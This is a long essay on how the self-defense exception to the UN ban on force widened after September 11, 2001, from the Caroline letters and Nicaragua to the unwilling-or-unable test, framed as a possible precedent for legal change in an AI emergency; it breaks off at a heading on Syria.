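# The expansion of self-defense after September 11 as a precedent for legal change in an AI emergency

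## The law on force before September 2001

International law forbids states to use military force against one another, with few exceptions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many states accepted or tolerated a wider reading of one exception, self-defense, that covered force against armed groups in countries whose governments had not attacked anyone. Some writers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence is a comparable threat and calls for a similar change. In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a 2023 law journal note, Terranova expects that the idea of an "imminent" attack will have to adapt to AI, although her own proposals would narrow the right to use force. Whether the right could widen again, and what would be lost if it did, depends on how much the law changed after 2001, which can only be judged against the law as it stood before.

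### The Charter rules

The main text on the use of force is the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization. Article 2(4) obliges UN members to refrain, "in their international relations", from the threat or use of force against the territory or independence of any state. A government that fights rebels at home does not breach this ban, because it covers only what states do to each other. A guerrilla movement that attacks a state does not breach it either, because the article binds only states. Lawyers call such a movement, or any other body that is not an organ of a state, a non-state actor, and they call the country it operates from the host state.

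A government that wants to use force inside another country has three usual grounds. The host state may consent. The Security Council, the UN's body for peace and security, may authorize the operation under Chapter VII of the Charter. Without either, the government may claim self-defense under Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately. Mills (2011), in *Bereft of Life?*, points out that self-defense is the only exception to the ban on force that lets a state act on its own decision, which is why lawyers argue so hard over its wording.

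Two further limits, necessity and proportionality, come from outside the text of Article 51, and each rules out retaliation for its own sake. Necessity means that the state has no other way to defend itself. Proportionality means that it uses no more force than defense requires, which can be more or less than the attacker used.

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs against a UN member, without specifying who the attacker must be. An early American proposal had referred to "an attack by any State", but the phrase did not appear in the joint US-British draft or the Soviet draft used in the final negotiations. Nobody took minutes of the talks, so it is impossible to tell whether the omission was deliberate. Christian Tams, in his chapter of O'Connell, Tams and Tladi's *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019), concludes that the text on balance allows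 self-defense against armed groups. The opposing argument is that self-defense is an exception to Article 2(4)'s ban on force, which binds only states, so it ought to be triggered only by a wrong committed by a state.

A state that fires a missile at a militia camp in another country has to justify overriding that country's rights. The militia's guilt does not explain why the host state should have to accept the strike. Governments have therefore usually also accused the host of arming the group, sheltering it, or at least failing to stop it.

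### Custom, treaty and peremptory norms

Customary international law also governs the use of force, alongside the Charter. This unwritten law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required or permitted. That acceptance, the belief that the practice is a matter of law and not only of policy, is called *opinio juris*. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, explained that a rule on force can exist without perfect obedience, as long as states' conduct is generally consistent with it and they treat departures from it as breaches. The court added that a state confirms the rule when it breaks it but pleads one of its recognized exceptions.

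Under the court's test, the rule can change only if a state relies on a new right or a new exception and other states share that claim in principle. American officials had sometimes defended interventions by pointing to another country's ideology or its level of armaments, but the judges treated these as statements of policy rather than assertions of a legal right. This distinction is awkward to apply to self-defense, because a government that stretches Article 51 will nearly always say it is using the article in the ordinary way.

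The judges had to rely on custom in that case because the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes under multilateral treaties only if every treaty party affected by the decision was before the court. El Salvador would be affected and was not. The United States argued that the Charter had absorbed the customary rules, so the court had none left to apply. The International Court of Justice held that custom continues to apply alongside a treaty even where their content is identical, and here the content differs slightly. The Charter does not define "armed attack" or include a rule of proportionality. Custom does not make a report to the Security Council a condition of lawful self-defense, though a missing report may suggest that the state did not itself believe it was defending itself.

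Tams, in O'Connell and colleagues, thinks that lawyers have since relied too heavily on custom. A state that strikes inside another country on its face breaches both the UN Charter and the customary ban on force, so it needs a justification valid under both, and a purely customary right would not excuse a breach of the Charter. For Tams, state practice matters mainly as evidence of how to interpret Article 51. An interpretation agreed by all parties to the Charter would carry special authority, but the practice of some parties can only help clarify an unclear term. Whether lawyers rely on custom or interpret Article 51, they examine what governments did, what they said about it, and how other governments responded.

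Most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of and that only a later rule of the same rank can change. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, called it a "conspicuous example" of such a rule in 1966. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary state practice can widen the exception for self-defense. Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that interpretation may enlarge a peremptory norm but never shrink it, which would rule out a broader right of self-defense. Tams replies, in O'Connell and colleagues, that self-defense is part of the rule itself. In his view, only the ban on *unlawful* force is peremptory, and the normal methods of interpretation determine which force is unlawful. His logic is hard to fault, but it means that a new reading of the exception can weaken a rule of the highest rank.

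### The Caroline letters

The classic wording on imminence, or how close an attack must be before force to prevent it can count as self-defense, comes from a border incident. In December 1837 rebels against the colonial government in Canada, many of them Americans, held Navy Island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River and shelled the mainland from it. An American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried men and arms to the island. On the night of December 29 a force under British authority crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Waxman (2018) writes in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that probably one person died, while Kearley counts two dead in *Raising the Caroline*.

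Britain claimed self-defense. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in a letter to the British minister in Washington on April 24, 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, its forces could do nothing unreasonable or excessive, since an act that necessity justifies must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". Webster repeated the key passage to Lord Ashburton, a special British envoy, on July 27, 1842. Ashburton accepted the standard, but the two governments still disagreed about the facts.

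Lawyers now cite Webster's sentence as the test for anticipatory self-defense, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. The history fits that use badly. The rebels had occupied Canadian soil and opened fire weeks before the raid, so the British were answering an attack already under way, as Waxman concedes in correcting his own earlier accounts. Kearley objects that Webster was writing about force on the territory of a country at peace that, in Webster's view, had done Britain no legal wrong, and that commentators turned his words into a general rule for all self-defense only after 1945. In Webster's day, states needed no legal justification for going to war, and a plea of self-defense mattered only for force used in peacetime.

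In context, the *Caroline* incident looks more like an early version of the strikes on armed groups abroad that became more common after 2001 than a precedent for striking first. Sir George Arthur wrote to London in 1838 that the American authorities "were either unable or unwilling to prevent aggression against Canada". Governments later turned the phrase "unable or unwilling" into a test for such strikes.

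Lawyers still disagreed about how much of the older right of self-defense survived the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Defenders of the older right argued that the word "inherent" in the same article preserved the customary right as it stood in 1945, including the right to act in anticipation of an attack. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on anticipatory self-defense in 1986 because neither side had raised it.

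### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. It also had mines laid in Nicaraguan waters and supported attacks on ports and oil installations. The United States argued that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador, and that its own actions were therefore collective self-defense, the right to help another state under attack. The International Court of Justice rejected that defense by twelve votes to three in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

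The International Court of Justice first distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from lesser forms, which are unlawful but do not trigger the right of self-defense. The distinction depends on an operation's "scale and effects", and a "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack. To decide who can commit an armed attack, the court borrowed from the Definition of Aggression that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. Armed attacks include an attack by regular troops across a border, "the sending by or on behalf of a State of armed bands" whose acts are as grave as an attack by regular troops, and the state's "substantial involvement therein".

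That last phrase was a diplomatic compromise. Thirteen mostly non-aligned states had wanted to rule out self-defense against indirect aggression altogether, while six Western powers had wanted to treat organizing or supporting armed bands as equivalent to direct aggression. The court took a position close to that of the thirteen. It held that an armed attack did not include "the provision of weapons or logistical or other support" to rebels. Such help might amount to a threat or use of force, or to unlawful intervention in another state's affairs, but these were less serious wrongs, and other states had no right to respond to them with collective force. The judges did not decide what the victim itself could do in response.

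The explanation takes up only a few sentences of a very long judgment, and it drew a sharp dissent from the British judge, Sir Robert Jennings. The majority never said what involvement, beyond supplying weapons, would count as "substantial". Jennings thought the ruling seemed to let a state do almost anything to its neighbor, short of attacking with its own troops, without exposing itself to force in self-defense. The American case was also weak on necessity. Mills recounts that the United States took its measures against Nicaragua months after the Salvadoran government had completely repulsed the rebel offensive.

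Lawyers still dispute whether the judgment applies to groups that no government sent. Mills reads it restrictively, as allowing self-defense only where the group's conduct legally counts as a state's. Lawyers call this link attribution, and it requires the state to have "effective control" of the operation in question. A group acting on its own could then never trigger the right, however much damage it did. But the judges devised the effective-control test to decide whether the United States was responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war. The self-defense claim before them concerned whether one state, Nicaragua, had attacked another, El Salvador, by arming rebels. They did not have to decide what a state may do about an independent group abroad, and they described armed attack by listing what the term includes. The wording of the judgment seems to leave the point open. Many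 lawyers nevertheless took *Nicaragua* to require attribution, and further rulings in 2004 and 2005 did not end the argument.

### Claims against armed groups before 2001

Governments had acted on a broader view of self-defense for decades. France raided Algerian independence fighters in Tunisia in the late 1950s and called it legitimate defense. In the late 1970s, Morocco claimed a right to enter Algeria in pursuit of the Polisario Front, which was fighting for Western Sahara. According to O'Connell and colleagues, other states did not firmly censure the French raids, and nobody challenged Morocco's view of self-defense when its claim came before the Security Council in 1979.

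South Africa and Israel faced much harsher criticism for attacking armed groups in other countries. The criticism was widespread and often came in strongly worded UN resolutions. In April 1980 the South African foreign minister wrote to the President of the Security Council to justify "protective action" against South West Africa People's Organization fighters operating from Zambia. In July 1981 Israel's ambassador went before the Council to defend Israel's attacks on the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Lebanon. Terranova quotes him invoking Article 51 and adding that Israel had done "what any self-respecting sovereign State would do in similar circumstances". When Israel bombed the PLO's headquarters in Tunis in 1985, the Council condemned the raid "vigorously" as an "act of armed aggression". It had condemned South Africa in similar terms in 1982 for an attack on Lesotho.

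The resolutions condemning these raids are good evidence that states regarded the raids themselves as unlawful, but much weaker evidence of a general rule against self-defense against armed groups. According to O'Connell and colleagues, governments objected in the debates that the facts were unproven, that the force was excessive or punitive, and above all that South Africa and Israel were illegally occupying the territory they claimed to be defending. Hardly any speaker addressed whether Article 51 covers cross-border attacks by non-state actors.

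In the 1990s, Turkey repeatedly sent forces into northern Iraq against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). When Iraq protested in 1996, the Turkish foreign minister answered that Turkey "cannot be expected to stand idle" while a terrorist organization exploited the power vacuum there. He complained that Iraq had lost control of the area, not that it had sent the fighters. This was a much weaker link to the host state than any the judges in *Nicaragua* had considered. In 1998, after bombs destroyed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States fired missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan and claimed self-defense against al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden.

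Reactions to both countries were mixed, and O'Connell and colleagues call the criticism "decidedly muted". In the American case, reactions depended largely on evidence. The strikes in Afghanistan, where the United States could make a credible case, met with considerable understanding. Few governments took a position on the legal principle, and some may have kept quiet to spare an ally or to save their effort for another dispute. Still, a state that bombed an armed group abroad in 1998 could expect far less trouble at the United Nations than Israel had met in 1985, though no treaty or judgment in between had set out a more permissive rule.

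## How states recognized a right of self-defense in September and October 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men hijacked four American airliners and flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. About 3,000 people died. Twenty-six days later, the United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan, where the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had given al-Qaeda a base. The United States had already claimed self-defense when it struck al-Qaeda there in 1998. In 2001, however, other governments recognized a right of self-defense before the bombing began, through the Security Council and three defense treaties.

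### Resolution 1368 and the defense treaties

The Security Council's members first reacted in a press statement on the day of the attacks. They condemned the attacks and called on states to bring the "perpetrators, organizers and sponsors" to justice, but did not mention self-defense. The statement is recorded in Levitte (2001), *Letter dated 10 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative of France*, a report by the ambassador who presided over the Council in September.

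On September 12 all fifteen members of the Security Council stood to adopt Resolution 1368, a gesture the United Nations later described as "a departure from tradition". In the preamble, which gives the Council's reasons, they recognized "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence in accordance with the Charter". In the operative paragraphs, which contain its decisions and requests, they condemned the attacks as a threat to international peace and asked states to help bring the perpetrators to justice. They did not mention Afghanistan, but they warned that anyone who had supported or harbored the perpetrators would be held accountable, and they declared themselves ready to take further steps.

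Read literally, the reference to self-defense in Security Council Resolution 1368 changes nothing, since a right "in accordance with the Charter" is whatever right the Charter already gives. But the Council had condemned Israel's 1985 raid on the PLO in Tunis as aggression, and now its members brought up self-defense within a day of the attacks, before anyone had established who was behind the hijackers.

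NATO, the North American and European alliance, met the same day. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, and each then helps by taking "such action as it deems necessary". In NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001), the allies agreed that Article 5 would apply if it turned out that the attack "was directed from abroad". They did not ask whether a state had directed it. This departed from how the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee had understood the clause in 1949, as covering an attack by one state on another but not incidents created by "irresponsible groups or individuals". That last quotation comes from Morgan (2020), *The Right of Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, an Oxford thesis that defends a right of self-defense against armed groups.

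Two other alliances followed within ten days. On September 14 the United States and Australia concluded that ANZUS, a defense treaty that also includes New Zealand, applied to the attacks, according to a timeline from the State Department's International Information Programs. On September 19 the Organization of American States (OAS) invoked the Rio Treaty, the mutual defense pact of the Americas. *Terrorist Threat to the Americas* (2001), a resolution the OAS foreign ministers adopted on September 21, recalled the right of self-defense and treated the attacks as attacks on every American state.

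The Rio Treaty covers "an armed attack by any State", almost the same words that the drafters of Article 51 had dropped in 1945. Ministers invoked the treaty ten days after the attacks without mentioning this inconvenient phrase. Morgan infers that governments in the Americas no longer thought of self-defense as a matter between states. That may be right, but the ministers may not have meant to reinterpret the phrase.

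On October 2 an American official, Frank Taylor, briefed the NATO allies on the investigation. The alliance's secretary-general, Lord Robertson, then announced that the attack had come from abroad and that Article 5 applied (PBS NewsHour, 2001). NATO had never invoked the article before. Two days later the allies agreed to measures the United States had requested, including readiness to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and to provide early-warning aircraft. The United States ran the Afghan campaign outside NATO's command.

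### Resolution 1373

The Security Council returned to the subject on September 28. It opened its meeting at 10:50 p.m., adopted *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) without a dissenting vote and closed at 10:53. The members again put self-defense in the preamble, where they reaffirmed the right "as reiterated in resolution 1368" and the need to combat terrorist threats "by all means, in accordance with the Charter".

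The resolution's operative paragraphs deal with terrorist financing, safe haven and law enforcement. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered all states to criminalize collecting funds for terrorism and to freeze the assets of terrorists and their helpers. States had to refrain from any support for terrorists, "active or passive", deny safe haven to those who finance, plan or commit terrorist acts, and stop them from using their territory against other states. Every government had to report on its compliance within 90 days to a new Council committee, chaired by Britain. The Council set no end date for these duties and did not define terrorism. In summing up the month, Levitte described the resolution as dealing with terrorist financing and cooperation between states, and did not mention force.

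Some lawyers have nevertheless read an authorization of force into the two resolutions of September 2001, mainly because their preambles include the words "by all means" and because the Council's members knew by late September what the United States was planning. Terry (2011), in *The War in Afghanistan*, gives good reasons to reject this reading. The Council has never authorized force in a preamble. In 1990, it authorized force to remove Iraqi troops from Kuwait in a numbered paragraph of Resolution 678, which allowed states "to use all necessary means". Neither of the 2001 resolutions has such a paragraph, and neither the United States nor Britain claimed to have the Council's permission when they went to war.

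Terry also rejects the more modest claim that the Council certified that the conditions of Article 51 were met, so that they need no further examination. He again draws a comparison with 1990. In Resolution 661, the Council affirmed the right of self-defense "in response to the armed attack by Iraq against Kuwait", naming attacker and victim. In 2001 it referred to "terrorist attacks" and a "threat to international peace and security", but did not use the words "armed attack" in either resolution. Two lawyers whom Terry quotes, Ruys and Verhoeven, take this as a sign that the Council hesitated to accept self-defense against private groups. The members may also just have avoided a hard question to stay unanimous. Either way, they left it to the United States to show that Article 51 applied.

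After Resolution 1373, the Taliban were violating a binding Security Council decision by letting al-Qaeda train on their territory. They were already violating an older duty, stated by the General Assembly in 1970, not to acquiesce in the preparation of terrorism there. But such a breach does not by itself entitle another state to use force. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, even arming rebels did not justify force in self-defense, and the Council did not authorize any state to enforce the new duties militarily.

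### The letters of October 7

Between the two resolutions, the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and dismantle its camps, but the Taliban did not comply. On October 7 American and British forces struck al-Qaeda and Taliban targets, and both governments reported to the Security Council under Article 51. The American report was a one-page letter from the ambassador, John Negroponte, which the United Nations circulated as *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001).

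Negroponte chose his words about responsibility carefully. He called the events of September 11 "armed attacks", a term the Council had avoided. He wrote that al-Qaeda, "which is supported by the Taliban regime", had played "a central role" in them. He added that the Taliban's decision to let al-Qaeda use "the parts of Afghanistan that [the Taliban regime] controls" as a base had "made possible" the attacks and the continuing threat. He did not claim that the Taliban had ordered the attacks or known of them, and he did not accuse Afghanistan of an armed attack.

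The purpose he gave was "to prevent and deter further attacks", not retaliation. Britain likewise wrote that it was acting "to avert the continuing threat of attacks from the same source".

Negroponte also reserved a much wider freedom of action. He wrote that the inquiry was in its early stages and that self-defense might require "further actions with respect to other organizations and other States". Secretary-General Kofi Annan told reporters on October 9 that this sentence had caused "some anxiety among the membership", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Annan added that the Americans had described it as a way to keep their options open, not as a prediction. But Negroponte told reporters, speaking about self-defense, "I don't think that one would want to limit oneself in any particular ...", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2001). A year later the Bush administration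 claimed a right to act against threats that were not yet imminent.

The two ambassadors briefed the Security Council on the evening of October 8. The Council's president, Richard Ryan of Ireland, said that members "took note" of the letters and "were appreciative" of the presentations, as quoted by International Information Programs. He attributed the claim of self-defense to the two ambassadors. Annan observed that the Council had reaffirmed the right of self-defense and that the states concerned "have set their current military action in Afghanistan in that context". Neither man himself called the strikes lawful, but Ryan told reporters that the Council's unanimity was "absolutely maintained", and no member contradicted him. RFE/RL went further, reporting that the Council had accepted the American justification, and many lawyers have interpreted the meeting that way.

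### Support and objections

On September 21, the European Union declared that an American "riposte" would be legitimate. Britain joined the first strikes, and Canada, Australia, Germany and France promised forces. According to Morgan, Georgia, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Tajikistan, Turkey, Uzbekistan and others opened their airspace or facilities, while China, Egypt, Mexico and Russia announced their support. American records list more than 70 states that pledged military or intelligence help.

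The most useful evidence of *opinio juris* is a less conspicuous set of letters to the Security Council. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Poland each wrote, the last of them in March 2002, to say that they too were acting in collective self-defense. In doing so, each government took a legal position of its own. Offers of intelligence or airfields are weaker evidence, because they show that a government wanted the operation to succeed but not that it had any particular view of Article 51.

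Few governments objected. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, called the strikes "an act of aggression that runs contrary to international law", in a statement quoted by The Independent. Iran called them "unacceptable", insisted that the United Nations should lead any response and closed its airspace to American missions. Syria also criticized them. Morgan, relying on the British scholar Christine Gray, counts Iraq as the only state that directly challenged the operation's legality. That is accurate if only explicit claims of illegality count, though Iran's demand for UN leadership comes close to one.

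Recknagel (2001) reported for RFE/RL the day after the first strikes that most Muslim governments had said little or nothing. Indonesia voiced "deep concern", and Jordan gave its full backing. Oman and the United Arab Emirates said they would not allow offensive operations from their soil. Analysts told Recknagel that the Gulf monarchies were willing to help quietly but feared their own citizens' anger at an attack on a Muslim country. Silence for such reasons does not show what a government thinks the law is.

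On October 10 the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a body of more than fifty mostly Muslim states, met in Qatar at Iran's request. RFE/RL (2001) reported that its foreign ministers urged the United States and Britain to avoid civilian casualties but did not condemn the strikes. The ministers rejected the targeting of any other member "under the pretext of combating terrorism", thereby opposing the wider freedom to act that Negroponte had reserved three days earlier.

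### Against al-Qaeda, against Afghanistan, or no new rule

Lawyers have drawn three different conclusions from these events. Morgan thinks states recognized a right of self-defense against al-Qaeda itself, whatever the Taliban's part in the attacks. She relies heavily on timing. The Security Council, NATO and the OAS all invoked self-defense before anyone had settled what the Taliban had done, so they cannot have relied on a finding that Afghanistan was the attacker. Both Article 51 and NATO's Article 5 require an armed attack, and al-Qaeda was the only attacker Negroponte later named.

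The argument from timing is much stronger for October 2 than for September 12. On September 12 nobody could rule out that a government had sent the hijackers, so a general reference to self-defense fitted the old law as well as any new one. By October 2 the NATO allies had heard the evidence, and they asked only whether the attack came from abroad. But a right of self-defense against al-Qaeda does not explain the whole operation. The United States and Britain bombed the Taliban's military installations as well as al-Qaeda's camps, and al-Qaeda's guilt alone does not justify attacking the army of the regime that hosted it.

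The harboring argument deals with that problem. On this view, the United States acted against Afghanistan, because the Taliban had made itself responsible for al-Qaeda's attack. Michael Byers, whom Morgan cites, points out that the Taliban gave bin Laden refuge, directly facilitated his actions and endorsed the attacks afterward. Official statements lend him some support. The Council had warned those who harbored the attackers, and Ryan reported that the strikes were aimed at "terrorists and those who harbor them".

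But harboring was not enough under the *Nicaragua* test, and no government produced evidence that the Taliban had sent anyone. The claim that the Taliban endorsed the attacks is no stronger. A state can become responsible for private acts by adopting them as its own, but Morgan notes that the Taliban distanced itself from the attacks and denied that bin Laden was capable of them.

The Taliban did not control all of Afghanistan either. Levitte recorded that in late September the Northern Alliance, its main armed opponent, was on the offensive in several northern provinces. Negroponte referred throughout to a "regime" and never to the Afghan government. But the Taliban did control the areas where al-Qaeda had its camps, and it had refused a demand to close them. The harboring argument describes these facts well, but it makes the war lawful only if states had lowered the threshold of attribution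 so that knowingly giving shelter and refusing to end it were enough, which would also be a new rule.

Others doubt that states made any new rule. Gray has suggested that the response in 2001 may have been a "one-off" that depended on the Security Council's affirmation and almost universal acceptance. Morgan objects that this would let states legalize unlawful force simply by agreeing on it, and that governments that invoke defense treaties are giving a legal response, not merely a political one. Her second point is sound, but the treaty that NATO's members invoked left each free to decide what to contribute, and a government can make a legal gesture out of sympathy without considering what it implies for later cases.

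Terry goes further than Gray and argues that the war was unlawful from the start. He accepts that the attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks, but argues that an armed attack must come from a state and that nobody could attribute al-Qaeda's acts to Afghanistan. He warns that if a group's presence on a country's soil were enough, a victim could attack a state that had done nothing wrong. He asks readers to consider the effect this would have on India and Pakistan in their conflict over Kashmir.

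Supporters of a wider right disagree about when it emerged. Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer, wrote in 2001 that "in a matter of a few days" practically all states had come to treat a terrorist attack as equivalent to aggression by a state. That is close to a claim of instant custom. Morgan thinks the right had been growing for decades. Scharf (2016), in *How the War Against ISIS Changed International Law*, dates the decisive change to 2015, after attacks by the Islamic State group on a Russian airliner and in Paris. If he is right, the near-unanimity of 2001 did not settle the law.

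The texts best support a narrower conclusion than Morgan's. States accepted force in self-defense after an attack by a group that no government was shown to have sent, and this went beyond the usual reading of the 1986 judgment. But every official justification of the strikes also mentioned the Taliban's support or shelter. Governments therefore never had to say whether they would accept the same force against a country that had tried and failed to expel the group, or had not known it was there.

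### The conditions of agreement

States readily recognized a right of self-defense in 2001 for reasons that had little to do with legal argument. The attack had already happened, so governments did not have to judge how likely an attack was or how soon it might come. Nobody could dispute its scale, and many governments had lost citizens. Negroponte's letter gave an early, inflated count of more than 5,000 dead, including nationals of 81 countries.

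States also soon knew who was responsible. The United States had shown its evidence to its NATO allies by October 2, and on October 8 Britain told the Security Council of its "clear conclusion" that bin Laden and al-Qaeda had planned and carried out the attacks. Iraq and Iran wanted the evidence made public, but hardly anyone proposed a different culprit.

The Taliban had almost no allies, and no major government stood to lose much if the regime fell. The Taliban had defied the Security Council's earlier resolutions, and on September 18 the Council's members unanimously told it to comply "immediately and unconditionally". Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with it, and neighboring Pakistan gave the United States access to its airspace.

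No permanent member of the Security Council was opposed either, though any of the five could have vetoed both resolutions. China announced its support, and Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told VOA, the American government broadcaster, that civilian casualties were his "only concern".

Finally, supporting the United States committed other states to little. The Council's wording did not oblige any government to accept a general right of self-defense against armed groups, and the defense treaties let each ally choose its own contribution. A state could back the war in Afghanistan without taking a position on later wars.

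## From Afghanistan to Syria: the unwilling-or-unable test

In October 2001 the United States and Britain could point to the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda. That argument did not apply to armed groups whose host states had not supported them. Over the next fifteen years the United States attacked groups in countries whose governments were its partners, had lost control of the area, or were fighting the same group. When those governments did not consent, it came to rely on the unwilling-or-unable test, which lets a victim state use force against a non-state actor abroad if the host state will not or cannot stop the threat.

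### How the test works

The first sustained study of the test is *Unwilling or Unable* (2012) by Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer. In her account, the test applies when a state has suffered an armed attack by a group based abroad and concludes that it needs force to stop further attacks. The victim asks the host state to consent to an operation or to deal with the group itself, unless there is good reason not to ask. If the host is willing and able to suppress the threat, the victim may not lawfully use force there. If the host refuses or lacks the means, the victim may use force, but no more than it needs to end the threat.

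Deeks treats the test as part of the requirement of necessity. A state defending itself against another state usually fights on the attacker's territory, so it has to show only that peaceful means would not work. A state pursuing a group fights in a country with which it may have no dispute, so it must also show that this country is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The lawyer Noam Lubell therefore calls the test "an additional limitation" on self-defense. Canadian lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope (2018) quote him in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, an article with the same title as O'Connell and colleagues' book.

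Lubell's description holds only if one accepts that a group can commit an armed attack without a state behind it, which Deeks states as a premise of her article. For lawyers who read the *Nicaragua* judgment as requiring attribution to a state, the test removes a limit on the use of force. A host state that fails to stop a group can be bombed under the test, whereas before, as Brunnée and Toope point out, it faced countermeasures short of force.

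Deeks traces the test to the law of neutrality, the rules for states that stay out of a war. A neutral state must keep the warring parties from using its territory. If it will not or cannot, the side harmed by this may attack its enemy there. Gill and Tibori-Szabó (2019), in *Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors*, find similar reasoning in a 1905 treatise by Lassa Oppenheim. He imagined a "body of armed men" preparing a raid from a neighboring country. The threatened state had to appeal to the local authorities if that could remove the danger, and could use force if the appeal failed, was impossible or would take too long. But Oppenheim wrote when states could still lawfully go to war, so his treatise cannot show that the exception survived the Charter's ban on force.

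Deeks's main complaint was that neither states nor scholars had explained what the test required. She collected 39 incidents from nearly two centuries in which a state had used force without the host's consent, mostly against armed groups, and drew six factors from them. The victim state should:

- prefer consent or cooperation to acting alone
- consider the nature of the threat that the group poses
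- ask the host to deal with it and allow time for a response
- make a reasonable assessment of the host's control over the area and its capacity to act
- assess the means that the host proposes to use
- take account of its past dealings with the host

These factors are her proposal for how states should apply the test, not a summary of rules they had acknowledged. She admitted that she had found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation. A critic emphasizes this admission in *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), but notes that the United States and Britain endorsed the test after her article appeared. The admission may be less damaging than it sounds, because a government claiming that the law permits it to act has little reason to speak of obligation. But few governments had claimed even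 that permission. On Brunnée and Toope's reading of her list, only Israel, Turkey and the United States had specifically invoked the test or something close to it, apart from Britain's arguments about the *Caroline*.

The word "unable" is harder to defend than "unwilling", because a government may be doing its best to stop an armed group. Deeks rejects a rule that would permit force only if the host had failed to act with due diligence, because a state under attack would have to endure further attacks for as long as a weak neighbor kept trying and failing to stop them. Brunnée and Toope object that the test she defends exposes countries to force because they are weak. A government that wants to stop a group but cannot must either consent to foreign operations or suffer them anyway. Both arguments seem right, and the choice between them depends on whether the victim or the host should bear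 the consequences of the host's weakness.

### Drone strikes and the bin Laden raid

Israel had used the words "unwilling or unable" about Lebanon in the Security Council in 1981, and Turkey had used them about Iraq in 1996. Russia made the same argument in 2002, when it bombed Chechen rebels in Georgia. The United States publicly criticized the bombing, but Deeks presumes that it disagreed with how Russia had applied the test rather than with the test itself.

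By then, American officials were developing the argument for their own use. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under President George W. Bush, repeatedly stated the test in a 2006 speech in London. While campaigning for president, Barack Obama said the United States should strike al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan if it had good intelligence and Pakistan was "unwilling or unable" to act. As president, he greatly expanded the use of armed drones there, and his administration also struck targets in Yemen and Somalia.

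Scharf cites the lack of significant protest against these drone strikes as a sign that the law was changing. But the strikes are weak evidence for the test, because a state that has the host's consent does not need it, and outsiders often could not tell whether the host had consented. Yemen's president publicly approved American strikes, Somali governments cooperated with them, and Pakistani leaders privately allowed some while condemning them in public.

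The raid that killed Osama bin Laden is a clearer case, because nobody claimed that Pakistan had agreed to it. On May 2, 2011, American troops attacked the house where he was living in Abbottabad, a garrison town. Al-Qaeda had committed an armed attack, but almost ten years earlier, so the United States had to point to a continuing threat to justify the raid as self-defense. Any judgment of how much of a threat bin Laden still posed from hiding rested on American intelligence.

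The United States did not ask Pakistan to arrest Osama bin Laden or to consent to the raid. Officials suggested that advance notice might have compromised the mission, and anonymous sources told the press that the administration mistrusted Pakistani intelligence. The decision not to ask fits Oppenheim's exception for appeals that are impossible or too slow. It also makes it harder to verify that Pakistan was unwilling or unable to act, since Pakistan never had the chance to refuse.

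Pakistan's army was presumably able to storm a house in a town where it trained its own officers, so the case for the raid depended on whether Pakistan was willing to act. A White House assessment in 2010 had described Pakistan's government and military as "unwilling to take action against al Qaeda and like-minded terrorists". But Pakistan had also helped capture several senior members of al-Qaeda, including the main planner of the September 11 attacks. Under Deeks's factor of past dealings, an American official could cite the assessment and a Pakistani official could cite the captures. The amount of force is the easiest part of the raid to defend, because a small raiding party endangered fewer bystanders than a bomb would have.

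Pakistan protested against an "unauthorized unilateral action". The United States had judged every step for itself. Deeks warns that this is dangerous because a host state that considers such an operation unlawful could respond with force, and each state would then claim to be defending itself against the other.

Other states were much less tolerant of a similar operation by Colombia. In 2008, without Ecuador's consent, Colombia bombed a camp just inside Ecuador belonging to the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, and killed the group's second-in-command. According to Deeks, the Organization of American States (OAS) condemned Colombia and disregarded even standard self-defense arguments that would have supported Colombia. The OAS had treated the September 11 attacks as attacks on all its members.

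### The search for a legal basis in Syria

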